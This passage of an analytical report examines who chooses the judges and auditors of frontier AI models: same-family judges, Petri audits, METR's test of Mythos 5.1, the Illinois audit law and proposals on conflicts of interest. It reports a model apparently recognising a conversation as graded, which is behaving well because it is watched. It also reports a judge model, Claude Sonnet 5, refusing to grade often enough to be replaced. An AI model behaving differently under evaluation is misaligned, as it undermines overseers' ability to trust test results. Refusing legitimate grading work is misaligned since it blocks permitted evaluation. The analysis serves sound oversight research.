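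This is good evidence that Petri can distinguish a safe model from one without safeguards, whichever reliable judge it uses. It is weaker evidence about small differences, such as the one between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's own audit. The researchers also used models small enough to run on their own machines, so the result doesn't show how a Claude judge would score Claude. Some of Petri's other dimensions failed the same checks, either because they measured something unrelated to safety or because they never detected anything. Someone who registers a Petri audit in advance should therefore name the dimension as well as the judge.

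Researchers sometimes have to change judges for practical reasons. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) first used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge its two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Sonnet 5 refused to judge so often that the researchers replaced it with the average of three open models: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. None came from the same family as an auditor or a target. The replacement was sound and the researchers gave a reason for it, though naming a reserve judge in advance would have made it even stronger.

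### The case for using one's own grader

Anthropic explains one of the two judge replacements in the table. It replaced Gemini 3 Pro, DRACO's original judge, because that model is no longer available. It gives no reason for replacing Gemini 3 Flash on GDP.pdf, but that isn't evidence that it wanted a lenient judge. For the legal benchmark, Anthropic used a Claude judge because that was the benchmark's default.

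There are good general reasons for a company to use its own model:

- The company's own model may be the strongest judge available, and a weaker one may miss subtle misconduct.
- The material may be secret. Sessions in Anthropic's behavioural audit can include copies of its internal code and records of real work by its staff, which it could hardly send to a competitor.
- Thousands of sessions for each model need a judge that is available at once, often shortly before a release.
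- Another company's model may refuse to read harmful material, as Claude Sonnet 5 did. A developer can use a version of its own model that doesn't refuse.

The argument from strength doesn't apply to every row of the table. Anthropic graded several capability tests with Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7, which are older than the models it was testing, so a judge from another family might have done as well.

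A judge from the same family as the tested model may share its blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic card, notes that the evaluators came largely from the tested model's family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It calls the card thorough and does not conclude that the model is unsafe, only that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify.

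A model may also behave well because it expects to be graded. In one simulated conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 gave a dependent user appropriate emotional support. Anthropic's tool for translating a model's internal activity into text described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody in it had mentioned grading. This doesn't show that the model was tuned to a particular judge. But Anthropic's discussion of grader awareness doesn't identify the graders used in training, so a reader can't tell whether the audit's judge was one of them.

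A company could answer much of this criticism while keeping its own judge. It could run an open-weight model from another family on its own computers and have it rescore a sample of the sessions. This would keep confidential information inside the company and avoid the wait for an outside firm. The open model might be a weaker judge, but the company could publish both sets of scores and investigate the sessions where they differed most.

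The sample does not need to be large. Suppose the difference between the two judges' scores for the same session has a standard deviation of 2 points out of 10. The average difference then has a margin of error of about 0.2 points with 400 sessions and about 0.1 with 1,600. The company should include some sessions with another developer's model, to separate a judge's general leniency from a preference for its own model family.

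### Checking what a company leaves out

Anthropic used a model to check for selective reporting as well. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, together with access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate. Its reservations were about selection:

- The draft mentioned two observations only as part of a total, although staff had grouped them with an incident that the card describes in detail.
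- It left out one borderline result that was within the margin of error.
- Its list of the audit's blind spots omitted some gaps that staff had identified.

Anthropic published the review and its own reply. The company could not describe the two observations without a third party's approval, and it considered them less concerning than the incident in the card.

This check covers records that outsiders normally don't see, and publishing the prompt lets readers judge how Anthropic framed the question. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, a model from the same family as the one tested, and controlled what it could read. The card also omits how many reviews Anthropic ran on the draft. Stating that number would rule out the kind of selection that disclosure rules are meant to prevent.

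### Who chooses outside evaluators now

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself and brought in outside evaluators for others. One of them, METR, an organisation that tests what advanced models can do, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and assessed whether the model could automate AI research. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

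METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also thought Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks similar to one it did very well on, and suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model sped up their work. Outsiders can therefore contribute something even when the developer invites them. But METR did not set out to check whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its report is not an audit of the decision to release the model. The card's account of METR's work doesn't mention payment.

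Companies sometimes let whoever runs a benchmark choose the judge. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, ran one test in which a panel of leading models did part of the grading. Gray Swan, a security testing firm, tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for resistance to instructions hidden in web pages and other material. An outside tester that works with several companies can give all their models the same test, which a company's internal grader rarely does.

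Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page commits the company to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". That wording leaves Google to decide when outside involvement is appropriate, unless a law requires it.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires each large developer of leading models to retain an independent third party for an annual audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

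Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, another law firm's summary, describes the rules on independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety. Illinois goes considerably further than California and New York, which require developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

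But the developer still chooses the auditor. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable result this year, but an auditor may hope for next year's contract, as auditors could under Gujarat's old system. Term limits alone would not be enough, as they weren't in Gujarat.

The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, which is different from rescoring a model's answers. A developer could pass the audit by following its published procedures, even if those procedures used a judge from its own model family.

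### Proposals for stronger audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a profession of independent auditors, either commercial or non-profit, with credible oversight. It borrows several rules from older kinds of auditing:

- a public register of conflicts of interest
- a waiting period before staff can move between an auditor and a company it audits
- limits on selling other services to the same company
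- disclosure of any financial or advisory ties

It also treats revenue from one client as a problem once that revenue could reasonably appear to threaten the auditor's independence. An audit firm can reduce that risk by also working for other kinds of companies.

The rules are harder to apply in AI than in accounting, because few people are qualified and many of them own shares in the leading AI companies. The proposal therefore allows exceptions if the auditor justifies and prominently discloses them. This is reasonable for a young profession. But the rules deal with ties between an auditor and a developer, so a developer that chooses its own auditor can still pick one who has no such ties but is known for leniency.

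| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Safeguards | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's behavioural audit | Anthropic | Named judge, large common set of scenarios | A judge from another family |
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Outside researchers, some with their own tests | Selection by a third party, a mandate to check thresholds |
| Benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis runs the test | Grading outside the developer's control | Coverage of the behavioural audit |
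| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | No financial interest, no fee that depends on the result | Selection by a third party |
| Conflict rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* | The rules don't settle this | Register of conflicts, waiting periods, limits on other services | Assignment of the auditor, unless another rule adds it |

A developer in Illinois could add independent selection voluntarily. It could ask a neutral body to list the qualified firms, remove those with conflicts of interest and draw one at random for the developer to hire. It could also give the auditor a random sample of graded transcripts and let it choose a second judge to rescore them. With so few experts available, the list might contain only two or three names, and a developer might already know which was lenient. In that case, it would be better to publish the list and the drawing method before the audit, along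 with the name of any firm that declined.
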